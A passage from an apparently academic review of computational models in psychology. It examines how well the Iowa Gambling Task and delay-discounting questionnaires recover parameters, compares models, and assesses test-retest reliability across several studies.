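Discount rates (k) probably varied far more among the simulated people than they do among real people, which raises the recovery correlation. Log k had a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 3, so about one simulated person in six had a k below 0.0004 and another one in six had a k above 0.13.

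A rough test of whether this explains the gap uses the formula for the recovery correlation, s/√(s² + e²), where s is now the standard deviation of the true log k and e is the size of the error. If the real people's log k has a standard deviation of 1, a recovery correlation of 0.33 implies an error of about 2.9. With the same error and Kvam and colleagues' standard deviation of 3, the correlation would be 0.72. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of Ballard and colleagues' range.

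| Standard deviation of log k among the real people | 0.33 becomes | 0.51 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

In the community sample of Lopez-Guzman and colleagues, the mean k was about six times the median, which implies a standard deviation of 1.9 for ln k if k is log-normally distributed. That figure includes estimation error, so the true spread was probably smaller, and a value between 1 and 2 seems reasonable. The wider range explains much of the gap, but probably not all. The calculation also somewhat overstates how much the wider range explains, because it assumes the same error for everyone, and about 22 per cent of the simulated people had discount rates too low or too high for the questionnaire to measure.

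Another part of the explanation is how consistently the simulated people chose. Kvam and colleagues write that larger values of their choice parameter m mean more random choices, but m multiplies the difference in value in their formula, so larger values mean more consistent choices, as with β. *Hierarchies Improve Individual Assessment of Temporal Discounting Behavior* (Molloy, Romeu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula and describes m as sensitivity to differences in value. On this reading, the median simulated person had a consistency of 2.7, and about three-quarters were above the 0.1 used in the examples.

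Estimates of k are much more accurate for people who answer consistently. For someone with a k of 0.01 and a known β of 0.1, the standard error of log k from the 27 questions is about 0.5, but it rises to about 1.7 if β is 0.02. An error of 0.5 would produce correlations as low as Ballard and colleagues' only if real people hardly differed in k, so many of the people they simulated probably answered quite erratically.

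The fitting methods also differed. Kvam and colleagues trained their network on the same distribution that produced the test cases, and used that distribution as the prior in their separate Bayesian fits. Ballard and colleagues estimated parameters from each set of answers alone, without that advantage. A researcher with real participants also lacks it, and has to guess the distribution or estimate it from the group. Ballard and colleagues' figures are therefore the better guide to how well the questionnaire ranks ordinary respondents, though it can still separate very patient people from very impatient ones.

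### Asking more informative questions

Molloy and colleagues tested which parameter values make the hyperbolic model hard to estimate. They simulated people with 10,000 combinations of k from 0.01 to 1 and m from 0.05 to 5. Each simulated person chose between $50 later and a smaller sum today, and the parameters were estimated separately for each person. The posterior was typically 65 per cent as wide as the prior with 30 questions and 38 per cent as wide with 150. They recovered the parameters best when k was below 0.2 and m was below 1.

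High discount rates are hard to tell apart because they all make the delayed reward worth almost nothing. With a k of 0.5, $50 in 30 days is worth $3.10, and with a k of 1 it is worth $1.60. Only questions with a tiny immediate sum could separate these two rates. High values of m are hard to tell apart because a person with an m of 3 already makes almost no mistakes.

Molloy and colleagues also noticed that some high values of m only appeared to be well recovered. Their prior for m was uniform between 0 and 10, so an estimate based on no data would be 5, close to the highest true values in the simulation. The posterior was wide, which showed that the answers had contributed little. Hierarchical estimates were consistently closer to the truth, even with 150 questions.

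Choosing questions well helps more than adding questions. Ballard and colleagues suggest simulating a model with different parameter values beforehand and keeping the questions whose predicted answers change. Ahn and colleagues' adaptive method picks each question during the test to reduce the remaining uncertainty about k and β as much as possible. In their first session with college students, the posterior for log k had an average standard deviation of 0.12 (about 13 per cent of k), compared with 0.41 (about 50 per cent) for a staircase (titration) task of the same length.

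The adaptive questions also reduced the trade-off between the parameters. With the staircase, the students' log k correlated at 0.47 or more with the randomness of their choices (1/β), so steeper discounters also seemed more erratic. With the adaptive questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.25 among students and patients, and was below 0.1 in both sessions with 808 online workers.

Adaptive questions are tailored to each person, as they were in Ballard and colleagues' third design. Those questions were meant to produce a known effect, and most people answered them predictably, whereas the adaptive method selects questions whose answers are still hard to predict. Because it selects them on the assumption that the hyperbolic model is correct, they may be poorly suited to estimating s or α. A narrow posterior for k also doesn't protect against the bias from curved utility.

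## Comparing models of the two tasks

Every estimate of a learning rate or a discount rate depends on the model used. Researchers choose between models by comparing how well each accounts for the same choices. For both tasks, these comparisons have often given conflicting results, partly because they use different criteria.

### Fit with a penalty for extra parameters

A model with more parameters can nearly always make a person's choices more probable, because it has more ways to adapt to their chance quirks. Comparing likelihoods alone would therefore favor the most flexible model. Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

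AIC = 2p − 2·log L,

BIC = p·log n − 2·log L,

where p is the number of free parameters, n the number of choices and L the highest likelihood the model can reach. Lower scores are better, and BIC is the stricter of the two whenever there are more than seven choices.

VPP has four more parameters than PVL-Delta. For one player with 100 cards, its log-likelihood must be more than 4 higher to have the better AIC, and more than 9.2 higher to have the better BIC. This means the probability it gives to each of the player's choices must be, on average, about 4 per cent higher under AIC and 10 per cent higher under BIC.

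AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new choices. BIC approximates the probability of the data, averaged over all the parameter values the model allows, so a difference of 10 points corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1. *Discounting Behavior in Problem Gambling* uses BIC to compare quasi-hyperbolic discounting with the exponential and hyperbolic models, and lists the usual rules of thumb. A difference below 2 is weak evidence, 2 to 6 is positive, 6 to 10 is strong, and anything larger is very strong.

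These rules apply to a single comparison, and small differences add up over a group. Ligneul summed the scores of 504 IGT players and found VSE ahead of each of the five other models by more than 512 points, which he calls decisive, though the smallest gap is only about one point per player. In an analysis that lets different players follow different models, he estimated that more than 40 per cent followed VSE, so most may still have followed one of the others. The probability that VSE was the most common of the six models was above 0.99.

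The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) uses the whole posterior instead of the single best fit. Its penalty grows with how much the predicted probability of each choice varies across the posterior. A parameter that the data cannot determine can vary widely without changing the predictions, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty. AIC and BIC still add their full penalty for such a parameter. With 27 questionnaire answers, BIC adds 3.3 points for the time sensitivity s in Rachlin's model, whether or not the answers constrain s. The deviance information criterion (DIC) is similar to WAIC but measures flexibility by comparing the fit at the posterior mean with the average fit across the posterior.

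### One card ahead or a whole game

When researchers apply these criteria to the IGT, they usually score one-step predictions. The model receives the player's real choices and payoffs up to a given card and predicts the next choice. A model can therefore easily score well by predicting that the player will repeat the last choice. If a player stays with the same deck on 90 of 100 cards, the rule "same deck as last time" is right 90 per cent of the time, although it does not use the payoffs.

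Simulating a whole game is a harder test. The model receives only the fitted parameters and plays 100 cards, learning from its own payoffs. The repetition rule would stay with its first deck, which would match the player's favorite only by luck.

The two tests can lead to different conclusions about the same models. In *Absolute performance of reinforcement-learning models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (2014), the Expectancy Valence, PVL and PVL-Delta models all fitted two stylized data sets acceptably, but only PVL-Delta reproduced their patterns of play from its fitted parameters. The result was the same for five published data sets.

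Steingroever and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2010 study of chronic cannabis users by Fridberg and colleagues. Expectancy Valence predicted the users' next choices better than PVL-Delta did, but PVL-Delta simulated the deck choices of both the users and the controls more accurately. Expectancy Valence also predicted the users' choices worse than a baseline that ignores learning and gives each deck a fixed probability, equal to the share of cards the player took from it. A ranking of the learning models alone would not have shown this. Of the more than 30 studies that had used Expectancy Valence or PVL to compare groups, about a third did not report how well the model fitted.

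Even a correct model will be less accurate when simulating whole games than when predicting one card at a time. If the model gives a player's favorite deck a probability of 0.7 on every card and each of the other three 0.1, predicting the favorite would be right 70 per cent of the time, but a second game by the same player would match the first on only 52 per cent of cards. In Ligneul's data, one-step accuracy did not differ significantly between VSE (59.2 per cent) and VPP (58.7 per cent). Simulated games matched the players' real choices on 42.5 per cent of cards for VSE and 39 per cent for VPP, a significant difference. VPP has three more parameters than VSE, and some of them were probably fitting quirks in the players' choices that did not carry over to the simulations.

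A further test is to estimate a person's parameters in one task and use them to predict choices in another. This penalizes flexible models without an explicit complexity penalty, because parameters that capture the peculiarities of one task will not help in the next. However, even a correct model will fail if people do not bring the same habits to both tasks. Dai and colleagues used a related test when they favored PVL2 partly because its parameter estimates were similar in the Iowa and Soochow tasks.

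### Why the early comparisons disagreed

In 2005, Yechiam and Busemeyer compared 24 combinations of learning and choice rules and favored the decay rule. Three years later, Ahn, Busemeyer and two colleagues compared eight models and favored the delta rule instead, even though both studies tested predictions for a second task. Steingroever and colleagues suspected that differences between the participants were part of the reason. Ahn's healthy participants preferred the good decks, while those in Yechiam and Busemeyer's study, and later in Fridberg and colleagues' study, preferred the decks with rare losses, and which model performs best can depend on these preferences.

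The 2018 comparison by Haines and colleagues did not identify a best model either. ORL predicted the next choice about as well as VPP with three fewer parameters, and its parameters were easier to recover than those of PVL-Delta. But no model was clearly better at simulating whole games.

### The patterns a model can produce

To avoid depending on one group of players, Steingroever and colleagues used parameter space partitioning, which maps the patterns of play that a model produces across all its parameter values. They reused the grid of parameter values from their PVL-Delta simulations, simulated 100 players for each combination, and recorded which two decks those players chose most often. The share of combinations that produces a pattern measures how central that pattern is to the model. Ideally, a model should produce the patterns that real players show and few others.

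Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues extended the method to ORL and VSE, with almost 778 million parameter combinations for each. The table combines both sets of results, as percentages.

| Preferred decks | Expectancy Valence | PVL-Decay | PVL-Delta | ORL | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good decks (C and D) | 58.5 | 42.7 | 59.6 | 46.9 | 24.9 |
| Bad decks (A and B) | 15.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 24.7 |
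| Rare losses (B and D) | 7.5 | 36.3 | 11.8 | 5.5 | 25.7 |
| Frequent losses (A and C) | 9.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 44.4 | 24.2 |
| Any other pair | 8.9 | 20.2 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues see VSE's even spread as its main strength because it lets the model fit many kinds of player. They also argue that this spread explains why VSE fits most data sets better than ORL.

The last two columns, for ORL and VSE, seem to use a different count from the others. In both, the shares for good and bad decks add up to about 50 per cent, as do those for rare and frequent losses. This would happen if each game counted twice, once for whether the good decks beat the bad ones and once for whether the decks with rare losses beat those with frequent losses. A player who picked cards at random would then score 25 per cent on all four patterns, which is almost exactly VSE's result, so an even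 spread is weak evidence that a model describes people well.

A stricter count includes only games in which a player took at least 65 cards from one pair of decks. The bad decks were the preferred pair in 5 per cent of these games under ORL and 22 per cent under VSE. Comparing these figures with PVL's 0.5 per cent exaggerates the difference, because PVL's figure is a share of all parameter combinations. Healthy people are a better comparison. Among the 211 healthy players with a preference this strong, about 9 per cent favored the bad decks, 26 per cent the good decks and 66 per cent the decks with rare losses. That last share is only 8 per cent under ORL and 47 per cent under VSE. VSE's advantage is therefore in reproducing players who avoid frequent losses, but it produces too many who prefer the bad decks.

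The shares also depend on the range of values the researcher allows. The PVL grid covered loss aversion from 0 to 5, so four-fifths of it describes people who feel losses more strongly than gains, and such people rarely prefer the bad decks. If every combination that favors the bad decks has a loss aversion below 1, a grid from 0 to 1 would raise their share from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent without any change to the model. VSE's exploration bonus φ and ORL's two weights have no natural limits. At a strongly negative φ, a simulated player tends to stay with the first deck they settle on, almost regardless of what it pays, so a wide range for φ would make VSE's shares more even.

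Steingroever and colleagues warn that a model may still explain a pattern that it produces with only a small share of its parameter values, because the people who show the pattern may all have values in that small region. The method is more convincing when no parameter values produce the pattern. Expectancy Valence never produced a pronounced preference for the decks with rare losses anywhere in their grid, although this is the most common pronounced preference among healthy players. All three models they tested also switched decks too rarely. Players with a pronounced preference still changed decks on an average of 35 to 47 per cent of the last 50 cards, while simulated players with similar preferences averaged 10 per cent or less.

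### Can the comparison pick the true model?

Unlike these tests, model recovery checks whether a comparison would find the right model if it were among the candidates. The researcher simulates data from each model, fits all the models to each data set, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data.

Ligneul tested model recovery for six IGT models. He recovered Expectancy Valence, PVL-Decay and VSE well, except that BIC preferred PVL-Decay for data generated by VSE, probably because it penalizes VSE's extra parameter more heavily. He recovered ORL, PVL-Delta and VPP poorly. On at least one criterion, VSE, PVL-Decay and VPP all fitted ORL's data better than ORL did, and every other model fitted PVL-Delta's data better than PVL-Delta did, and likewise for VPP.

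This weakens the evidence against ORL. If model comparison can favor VSE on data from simulated ORL players, then favoring VSE on data from real players does not rule out that they learn as ORL describes. Ligneul's simulations used the same number of cards as the real games, so the problem probably affects most IGT studies.

### Whether the search for an IGT model is over

Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues suggest that the search for a suitable IGT model may have ended with VSE, although they also write that no single model is best for every data set. They base this on a comparison of ORL and VSE on 1,428 records from 45 data sets, and did not fit the four older models. VSE was clearly better in about half of the data sets and ORL in five. In the rest, neither was clearly better.

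They used AIC, BIC and WAIC. ORL and VSE both have five parameters, so the penalties cancel and the difference between the models is the same on AIC and BIC. The agreement between AIC and BIC therefore adds no evidence.

The tally also understates VSE's performance. One of ORL's five wins came from 20 simulated players, and Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues had generated half of them with VSE. Random guessing would give a WAIC of 20 × 100 × 2·log 4, or about 5,545. VSE scored 5,489, barely better than guessing, while ORL scored 2,942. VSE could not fit its own players that badly unless the fitting procedure had failed. VSE also scored close to the guessing level in two more of ORL's wins, so only two of the five look genuine.

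On the other hand, the sample is smaller and less independent than it looks:

- Forty of the records are simulated players.
- Another 469 come from about 109 people who played three or five times in studies of brain stimulation. The 17 healthy adults in two of those studies have identical exploration counts in all five conditions, so they are probably the same people.
- The pool includes 504 healthy people from the collection in which Ligneul had already found VSE best.

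Without the simulated players and repeat sessions, about 1,000 people remain, and roughly half of them are not new evidence for VSE.

*Forgetting phenomena in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Yang, Xie and Wang, 2025) proposed the four-parameter Exploitation and Exploration with Forgetting (EEF) model and compared it with VSE on the same 504 people that Ligneul used. EEF uses VSE's equations but sets both the retention rate and the exploration learning rate to 1 − λ, where λ is a single forgetting rate. EEF did better than VSE on AIC and BIC but slightly worse on free energy, which approximates the same averaged probability that BIC estimates.

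EEF probably won mostly because it has one parameter fewer than VSE, which saves 1,008 AIC points or about 2,320 BIC points over 504 people. It did not clearly fit the choices better. One-step accuracy was 58.1 per cent for EEF and 58.6 per cent for VSE, and simulated games matched the players' choices on 42.0 per cent of cards for EEF and 41.6 per cent for VSE. Neither difference was significant.

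Yang and colleagues also gave EEF an advantage by basing its starting values for the four decks on the first choices of the same 504 people, 38 per cent of whom began with deck A. EEF therefore used some of the data it was tested on, but this adds only about 54 points on the first choice, too little to matter here.

None of the six models that Yang and colleagues simulated reproduced the way people avoid a deck that has just cost them money. After a loss, players waited an average of 6.2 cards before returning to the same deck, while the models returned after 3.6 to 4.1. Choosing at random would give an average of 4. EEF came closer to players' behavior on exploration. Players drew from four different decks in a row about 1.5 times as often in the first half of the game as in the second. EEF matched this ratio almost exactly, while VSE gave 2.4 and ORL 3.0.

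However, ORL fitted best of the models tested in *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, which used a virtual-reality version of the IGT. VSE and EEF are the strongest candidates for healthy players, but their lead is small, and researchers studying a new group of patients have good reason to fit ORL as well.

### Naming the model behind 27 answers

Discounting models are easier to simulate because the questions do not depend on earlier answers, but comparisons between them have similar problems. When Ballard and colleagues ranked their 11 models by WAIC, the additive utility model came first in two of the three designs, but one of its parameters was almost impossible to recover even with 380 questions. WAIC estimates how well a model predicts, and a model can predict well even when a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. The model that best predicts choices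 may therefore give poor estimates of individual people's parameters.

Kvam and colleagues tested whether 27 questionnaire answers are enough to identify the model that produced them. They simulated people using the hyperbolic, corrected Rachlin and direct difference models, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Method | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained on simulated answers | about 70% |
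| WAIC | 51% |
| DIC | 47% |
| BIC | 37% |

BIC's result is close to what it would score by always choosing the hyperbolic model, which has the fewest parameters. BIC's penalty for extra parameters makes this likely, because a model with one more parameter has to make the 27 answers at least 5.2 times as probable to beat the hyperbolic model. For many people it cannot, as with the three respondents in the earlier example who gave identical answers even though their curves differed widely.

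The network's 70 per cent is probably near the limit of what the questionnaire allows, because it was trained and tested on answers from the same simulated population. Real people may follow none of the three models, and their parameter values may be distributed differently, so the network would probably score lower on their answers.

Adding people helps identify the right model only if the errors are random. Suppose a criterion selects the right model for 51 per cent of people and splits its errors evenly between the other two. In a group of 100 people who all follow the same model, it would almost certainly select that model most often. But if a criterion wrongly assigns nearly everyone to the hyperbolic model, a larger sample only makes that result look more certain.

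A BIC ranking from this questionnaire that puts the hyperbolic model first is therefore weak evidence that people discount hyperbolically, since the same ranking would be likely if most of them followed one of the other two models. A win for a more complex model is stronger evidence, because its better fit outweighed the penalty for extra parameters. With more questions, or better chosen ones, the criteria should pick the correct model more often, but researchers can only know how much more often by running the same test on their own questions.

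The choice of model also changes how impatient participants appear to be. In *Impulsivity relates to striatal gray matter volumes in humans*, an AIC comparison gave a probability of 0.99 to a model that adds curved utility to the hyperbola. The median discount rate was 0.03 under that model and 0.07 under the standard hyperbolic model.

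## Whether a person's parameters stay the same

Parameter recovery relies on simulated people. To measure test-retest reliability, researchers have real people repeat the task after days or weeks and check whether each person's estimates are similar. Good recovery does not guarantee good reliability, because people may change between sessions or play differently once they know the task.

Poor recovery limits reliability because both estimates contain noise, as they did across Ballard and colleagues' question sets. Recovery of ORL's reward learning rate averaged 0.68, so its retest correlation could reach only about 0.46 (0.68 squared), even if no one's learning rate changed.

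### Why a robust effect can rank people poorly

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that "reliable" has two meanings in psychology. Experimenters call an effect reliable if nearly every study finds it. For research on individual differences, a measure is reliable if it ranks people consistently. The usual index is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions),

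where the last term covers changes shared by the whole group, such as everyone improving with practice.

The Stroop task, the example in *Reliability and statistical power*, asks people to name the ink color of a word that may spell a different color. Suppose the conflict slows people by 60 milliseconds on average, and the task measures each person's slowing with an error of 20 milliseconds. The table compares a group of similar people with a more varied one, assuming each person's true slowing stays the same between sessions.

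| | Similar people | Varied people |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowing | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Standard deviation of true slowing | 10 ms | 60 ms |
| Standard deviation of the error | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| People whose measured slowing is above zero | 99.6% | 83% |
| ICC | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Chance that two people keep their order at a retest | 56% | 86% |

The effect looks more robust in the similar group, where almost everyone shows it, but a retest there reorders people nearly at random.

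*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that reliability matters for comparing patients with controls as well as for correlations, because a difference between patients and controls is also a difference between people. Some researchers have concluded that it matters only for correlations. Measurement error multiplies the standardized difference by the square root of the ICC. A true difference of half a standard deviation therefore appears as 0.47 at an ICC of 0.9 and as 0.22 at an ICC of 0.2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, a study would need about 70 people per group in the first case and over 300 in the second.

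### Two games a month apart

Sullivan-Toole and colleagues gave the original IGT to 50 undergraduates and repeated it about a month later with 46 of them. They scored the games by the share of cards from the good decks and also fitted ORL. They calculated each measure's retest correlation in two ways. The separate method estimates the measure in each session on its own, then correlates the estimates. The joint method fits both sessions in one hierarchical model, with the correlation between people's true values in the two sessions as a parameter. Its prior treats every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely.

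| Measure | Separate fits (95% interval) | Joint fit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good cards | 0.37 (0.04 to 0.63) | 0.41 (0.09 to 0.69) |
| Reward learning rate | 0.39 (0.10 to 0.61) | 0.73 (0.44 to 0.99) |
| Punishment learning rate | 0.36 (0.05 to 0.59) | 0.67 (0.33 to 0.99) |
| Decay K | 0.52 (0.25 to 0.71) | 0.78 (0.53 to 0.98) |
| Win-frequency weight βF | 0.39 (−0.02 to 0.68) | 0.64 (0.33 to 0.92) |
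| Perseverance weight βP | 0.65 (0.39 to 0.76) | 0.82 (0.65 to 0.97) |

With separate fits, the model's learning rates were no more reliable than a simple count of good cards. Joint fits gave much higher reliability estimates, but with 50 people these are imprecise, and the learning rates could be anywhere from weakly to almost perfectly stable.

Players also start a second game already knowing something about the decks. According to *Cognitive chicken or the emotional egg*, this learning cannot be undone, and practice effects in the IGT can last for years. In *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version*, healthy players' net scores rose over three games in a row. If everyone improved by the same amount, the retest correlation would stay the same, but an ICC that measures agreement between the actual values would fall. The correlation falls when some people remember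 more than others. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues suspect that this happened in their study, where average performance hardly changed but the spread between players grew.

### What the joint model improves

The increase from 0.39 to 0.73 could mean that the joint model measures people better, or that it reports a different quantity. *Test-retest reliability of the play-or-pass version of the Iowa Gambling Task* (Haynes, Haines and colleagues, 2024) extends the joint approach to a version in which the computer offers one deck at a time. Haynes and colleagues note that a well-specified joint model is mathematically equivalent to classical test theory's correction for noise, which divides an observed correlation by the reliability of the measurements.

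The ORL recovery correlations that Zuo and colleagues reported allow a rough version of this correction. Dividing each separate figure by the square of the matching recovery correlation gives 0.84 for the reward learning rate, 0.76 for the punishment learning rate, 1.03 for K, 0.52 for βF and 0.77 for βP. The calculation is crude, because the recovery correlations come from other people and the value for K is above 1, the maximum for a correlation. Still, four of the five results are within about 0.12 of the joint estimates, which suggests that the joint model's gains come mainly from removing noise from the correlation.

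An idealized example separates real change in people's parameters from estimation error. Suppose people's true values have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.7 between sessions, and each session's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Retest correlation of separate estimates | 0.35 |
| Retest correlation as a parameter of the joint model | 0.70 |
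| Retest correlation of individual estimates taken from the joint model | 0.88 |
| Correlation of separate estimates with the true values | 0.71 |
| Correlation of joint estimates with the true values | 0.75 |

The reported reliability doubles, but the individual estimates improve only a little. They would rank two people correctly 77 per cent of the time instead of 75. The improvement comes from using each game to inform the estimate for the other, so it requires a second session and doesn't help a clinician who tests a patient once.

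The 0.88 in the table can mislead researchers who extract each person's estimates from a joint model and correlate them. The model pulls a person's two estimates toward each other, so they agree more closely than the true values do. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023) avoids this problem by reporting only the correlation estimated inside the model.

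In response to the charge that their method inflates reliability, Sullivan-Toole and colleagues note that the joint model barely improved the reliability of the share of good cards. This rules out an automatic increase, but the comparison is not quite fair. Their model for the share treats the 100 choices as independent draws, like coin tosses, and so assumes that the share contains little noise, which means the correction is bound to be small. Real choices are not independent, since players repeat and avoid decks, so the share may be noisier than that model assumes.

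If the joint model measured individuals much better, its estimates should correlate more strongly with other information about them. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues compared the ORL parameters with questionnaires on mood, motivation and symptoms of depression. The correlation between the punishment learning rate and one depression scale rose from 0.28 with separate fits to 0.40 with the joint model. But only five of the 105 correlations they list for the joint model have a 95 per cent interval that clearly excludes zero, compared with four for the separate fits. Chance alone would produce about five. They describe these comparisons as exploratory, and the counts are little evidence that the individual estimates became more informative.

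The joint figure is still useful because it estimates how stable a trait is apart from the noise. Researchers can use it to judge whether a longer or better task could measure the trait well, and use the separate figure to judge how far to trust the estimates they already have.

### Evidence from other learning and gambling tasks

Mkrtchian and colleagues tested 50 healthy adults twice, two weeks apart, on two tasks related to the IGT. In the restless four-armed bandit, players choose among four options whose win and loss probabilities drift during the game. In the calibrated gambling task, they choose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble and get no feedback. The computer sets the offers near each person's indifference point. The separate figures below are ICCs for absolute agreement, and the joint figures are correlations.

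| Task | Parameter | Separate fits | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Reward learning rate | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Bandit | Punishment learning rate | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Bandit | Reward sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Bandit | Punishment sensitivity | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Bandit | Lapse (random responding) | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gambling | Loss aversion | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gambling | Risk aversion | 0.78 | 0.90 |
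| Gambling | Choice consistency | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Loss aversion was much more reliable here than its poor recovery in IGT models would suggest. The gambling task shows both possible outcomes and tests responses to gains and losses directly, which supports Ligneul's advice to measure loss aversion with a task other than the IGT.

The researchers also used each person's parameters from the first session to predict their choices in the second. Correcting the correlation cannot improve the results of this test. In the gambling task, a person's own parameters predicted 68 per cent of choices, better than either other people's parameters or the group average. In the bandit task, they predicted 42 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This was better than other people's parameters but not significantly better than the group average, so learning rates with a reliability of 0.6 added little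 to predictions based on how people in general play.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, which tested 548 people online and retested 115 after two weeks. The five tasks were a restless bandit, a choice between slot machines with different uncertainty, a gambling task, a task offering rewards for mental effort, and a perceptual task in which one answer paid more often. None was the IGT or a discounting task. Most parameters had excellent recovery, but their average retest reliability was only 0.43, compared with 0.64 in the joint model.

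The improvement did not extend to the perceptual task, where three of the four parameters had a reliability of about zero by either method. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* used a different learning task and reports a reliability of −0.45 for the punishment learning rate, from a joint fit to 57 people. Taken literally, this means that people who learned quickly from punishment at first tended to learn slowly later. A joint fit therefore does not guarantee high reliability, and it cannot add information that the choices don't contain.

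### The same parameter in a different task

A parameter that describes the person should also have a similar value in a similar task. Dai and colleagues tested this with their 53 opiate users and controls, who played 120 cards of the IGT and 120 of the Soochow Gambling Task. They fitted PVL2 to each game separately and compared the players' rankings.

| PVL2 parameter | Rank correlation between the two tasks |
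|---|---|
| Retention rate | 0.29 |
| Choice consistency | 0.47 |
| Outcome sensitivity | 0.27 |
| Loss aversion | 0.47 |

All four correlations are positive, and only one of the 17 other models also had correlations that were all positive and statistically significant. But they are modest: a person's rank on outcome sensitivity in one task accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in rank in the other, and even for loss aversion the figure is only 22 per cent. This is partly because the estimates, which came from one player at a time, are noisy. The Soochow task may also weaken the correlations. A bad deck there loses once in every five cards, so returning to it straight after a loss can make sense, whereas the models predict that players will avoid it.

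Pike and colleagues found even less agreement between their more varied tasks. Learning rates in the bandit and perceptual tasks were unrelated, although the perceptual task's poor reliability makes this a weak test. Only parameters resembling choice consistency were related across tasks. The strongest link, between the bandit and slot-machine tasks, was 0.23 and rose to 0.35 in a joint model. In an analysis of which parameters varied together, grouping them by task fitted the retest data better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure, though neither grouping fitted well. A learning rate from one task is therefore a poor guide to how fast the same person learns in another.

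### Repeating a discounting task

Delay discounting is better suited to retesting than the IGT because it has no decks to learn about. *Risky Decision-Making but Not Delay Discounting Improves during Inpatient Treatment* reports on 37 patients with alcohol and other drug dependence who were tested twice, four weeks apart. Their average IGT net score rose from 2.27 to 15.41, while their discounting did not change significantly. The higher IGT score may reflect practice, recovery during treatment, or both.

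*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (2024) pooled 30 publications on delay discounting and the related discounting of uncertain rewards. The average retest correlation was 0.67, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.62 to 0.72, and average discounting changed little between sessions. Reliability was highest for adults, for monetary rewards, and for retests within a month.

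Individual studies vary widely around that average. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites Kirby's correlations of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire reached only 0.51 among 97 people in *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports 0.52 to 0.59 across three sessions.

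These figures exceed the limit implied by Ballard and colleagues' simulations. Their best recovery correlation for the questionnaire under the exponential and hyperbolic models was 0.51, which would limit the retest correlation to about 0.26. Real people are probably more consistent than the simulated ones. Someone whose preferences do not follow a hyperbola appears inconsistent under the model, but may give the same answers a month later. The questionnaire therefore ranks people better than those recovery figures imply, at least when they answer the same questions again. Ballard and colleagues found little agreement across different sets of questions.

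### Choosing each question to be informative

The adaptive method of Ahn and colleagues tries to reduce the noise at its source. Every question offers a sum today or $800 later, and the computer chooses the sum and the delay:

1. It starts with a prior over the discount rate k and choice consistency β.
2. For each question it could ask, it calculates how much the answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about both parameters.
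3. It asks the question with the largest expected reduction.
4. It updates the probabilities with the person's answer and returns to step 2.

Suppose k is either 0.01 or 0.1, each equally likely, and the person never makes a mistake. A choice between $400 today and $800 in a week would reveal nothing about k, because the later sum is worth $748 if k is 0.01 and $471 if k is 0.1, so the person waits in both cases. With a delay of 30 days, the later sum is worth $615 or $200, so the person waits only if k is 0.01, and one answer identifies k. Real people make mistakes, so each answer only shifts the probabilities.

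Ahn and colleagues compared the adaptive method with a staircase (titration) task at seven fixed delays. Patients with substance use disorders and students answered 42 questions per session. Online workers answered 20 and used only the adaptive method. The table gives the reliability of log k between two sessions in the same visit, the number of questions needed to reach a reliability of 0.9, and the average posterior standard deviation of log k, which is lower when the estimate is more precise.

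| Group | Method | Highest reliability | Questions to reach 0.9 | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 students, first visit | Adaptive | 0.96 | 7 | 0.12 |
| | Staircase | 0.90 | Not within 42 | 0.41 |
| 58 students, second visit | Adaptive | 0.98 | 6 | 0.10 |
| | Staircase | 0.95 | 39 | 0.54 |
| 35 patients | Adaptive | 0.97 | 11 | 0.07 |
| | Staircase | 0.89 | 27 | 0.37 |
| 808 online workers | Adaptive | 0.97 | 11 | 0.34 |

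These reliabilities are inflated. Both sessions took place within one visit, and the online workers did them back to back, so people could remember how they had just answered. Ahn and colleagues also excluded anyone whose estimate was unusually uncertain, which removed 71 of the online workers. The comparison with the staircase is fairer because the same students and patients did both tasks.

Between the students' two visits, about a month apart, the adaptive method's reliability was about 0.8, a level it reached within 10 questions. The staircase method's reliability was mostly lower. Measurement error can explain little of the gap between 0.8 and a perfect correlation of 1. If the students' true log k had a standard deviation of 1, a measurement error of 0.12 would lower the correlation only to about 0.99. Assuming the hyperbolic model is right, most of the gap reflects real changes in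 how the students discounted or approached the task, and asking more questions at each visit would not remove it.

The method's most informative questions are also the hardest, because the two options are nearly equal in value, and for consistent people the computer soon repeats almost the same question. Ahn and colleagues mixed in easy questions to limit frustration. They also found that choice consistency was much less reliable than the discount rate, and they had no satisfying explanation for the difference.

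## What the scores and parameters say about impulsivity

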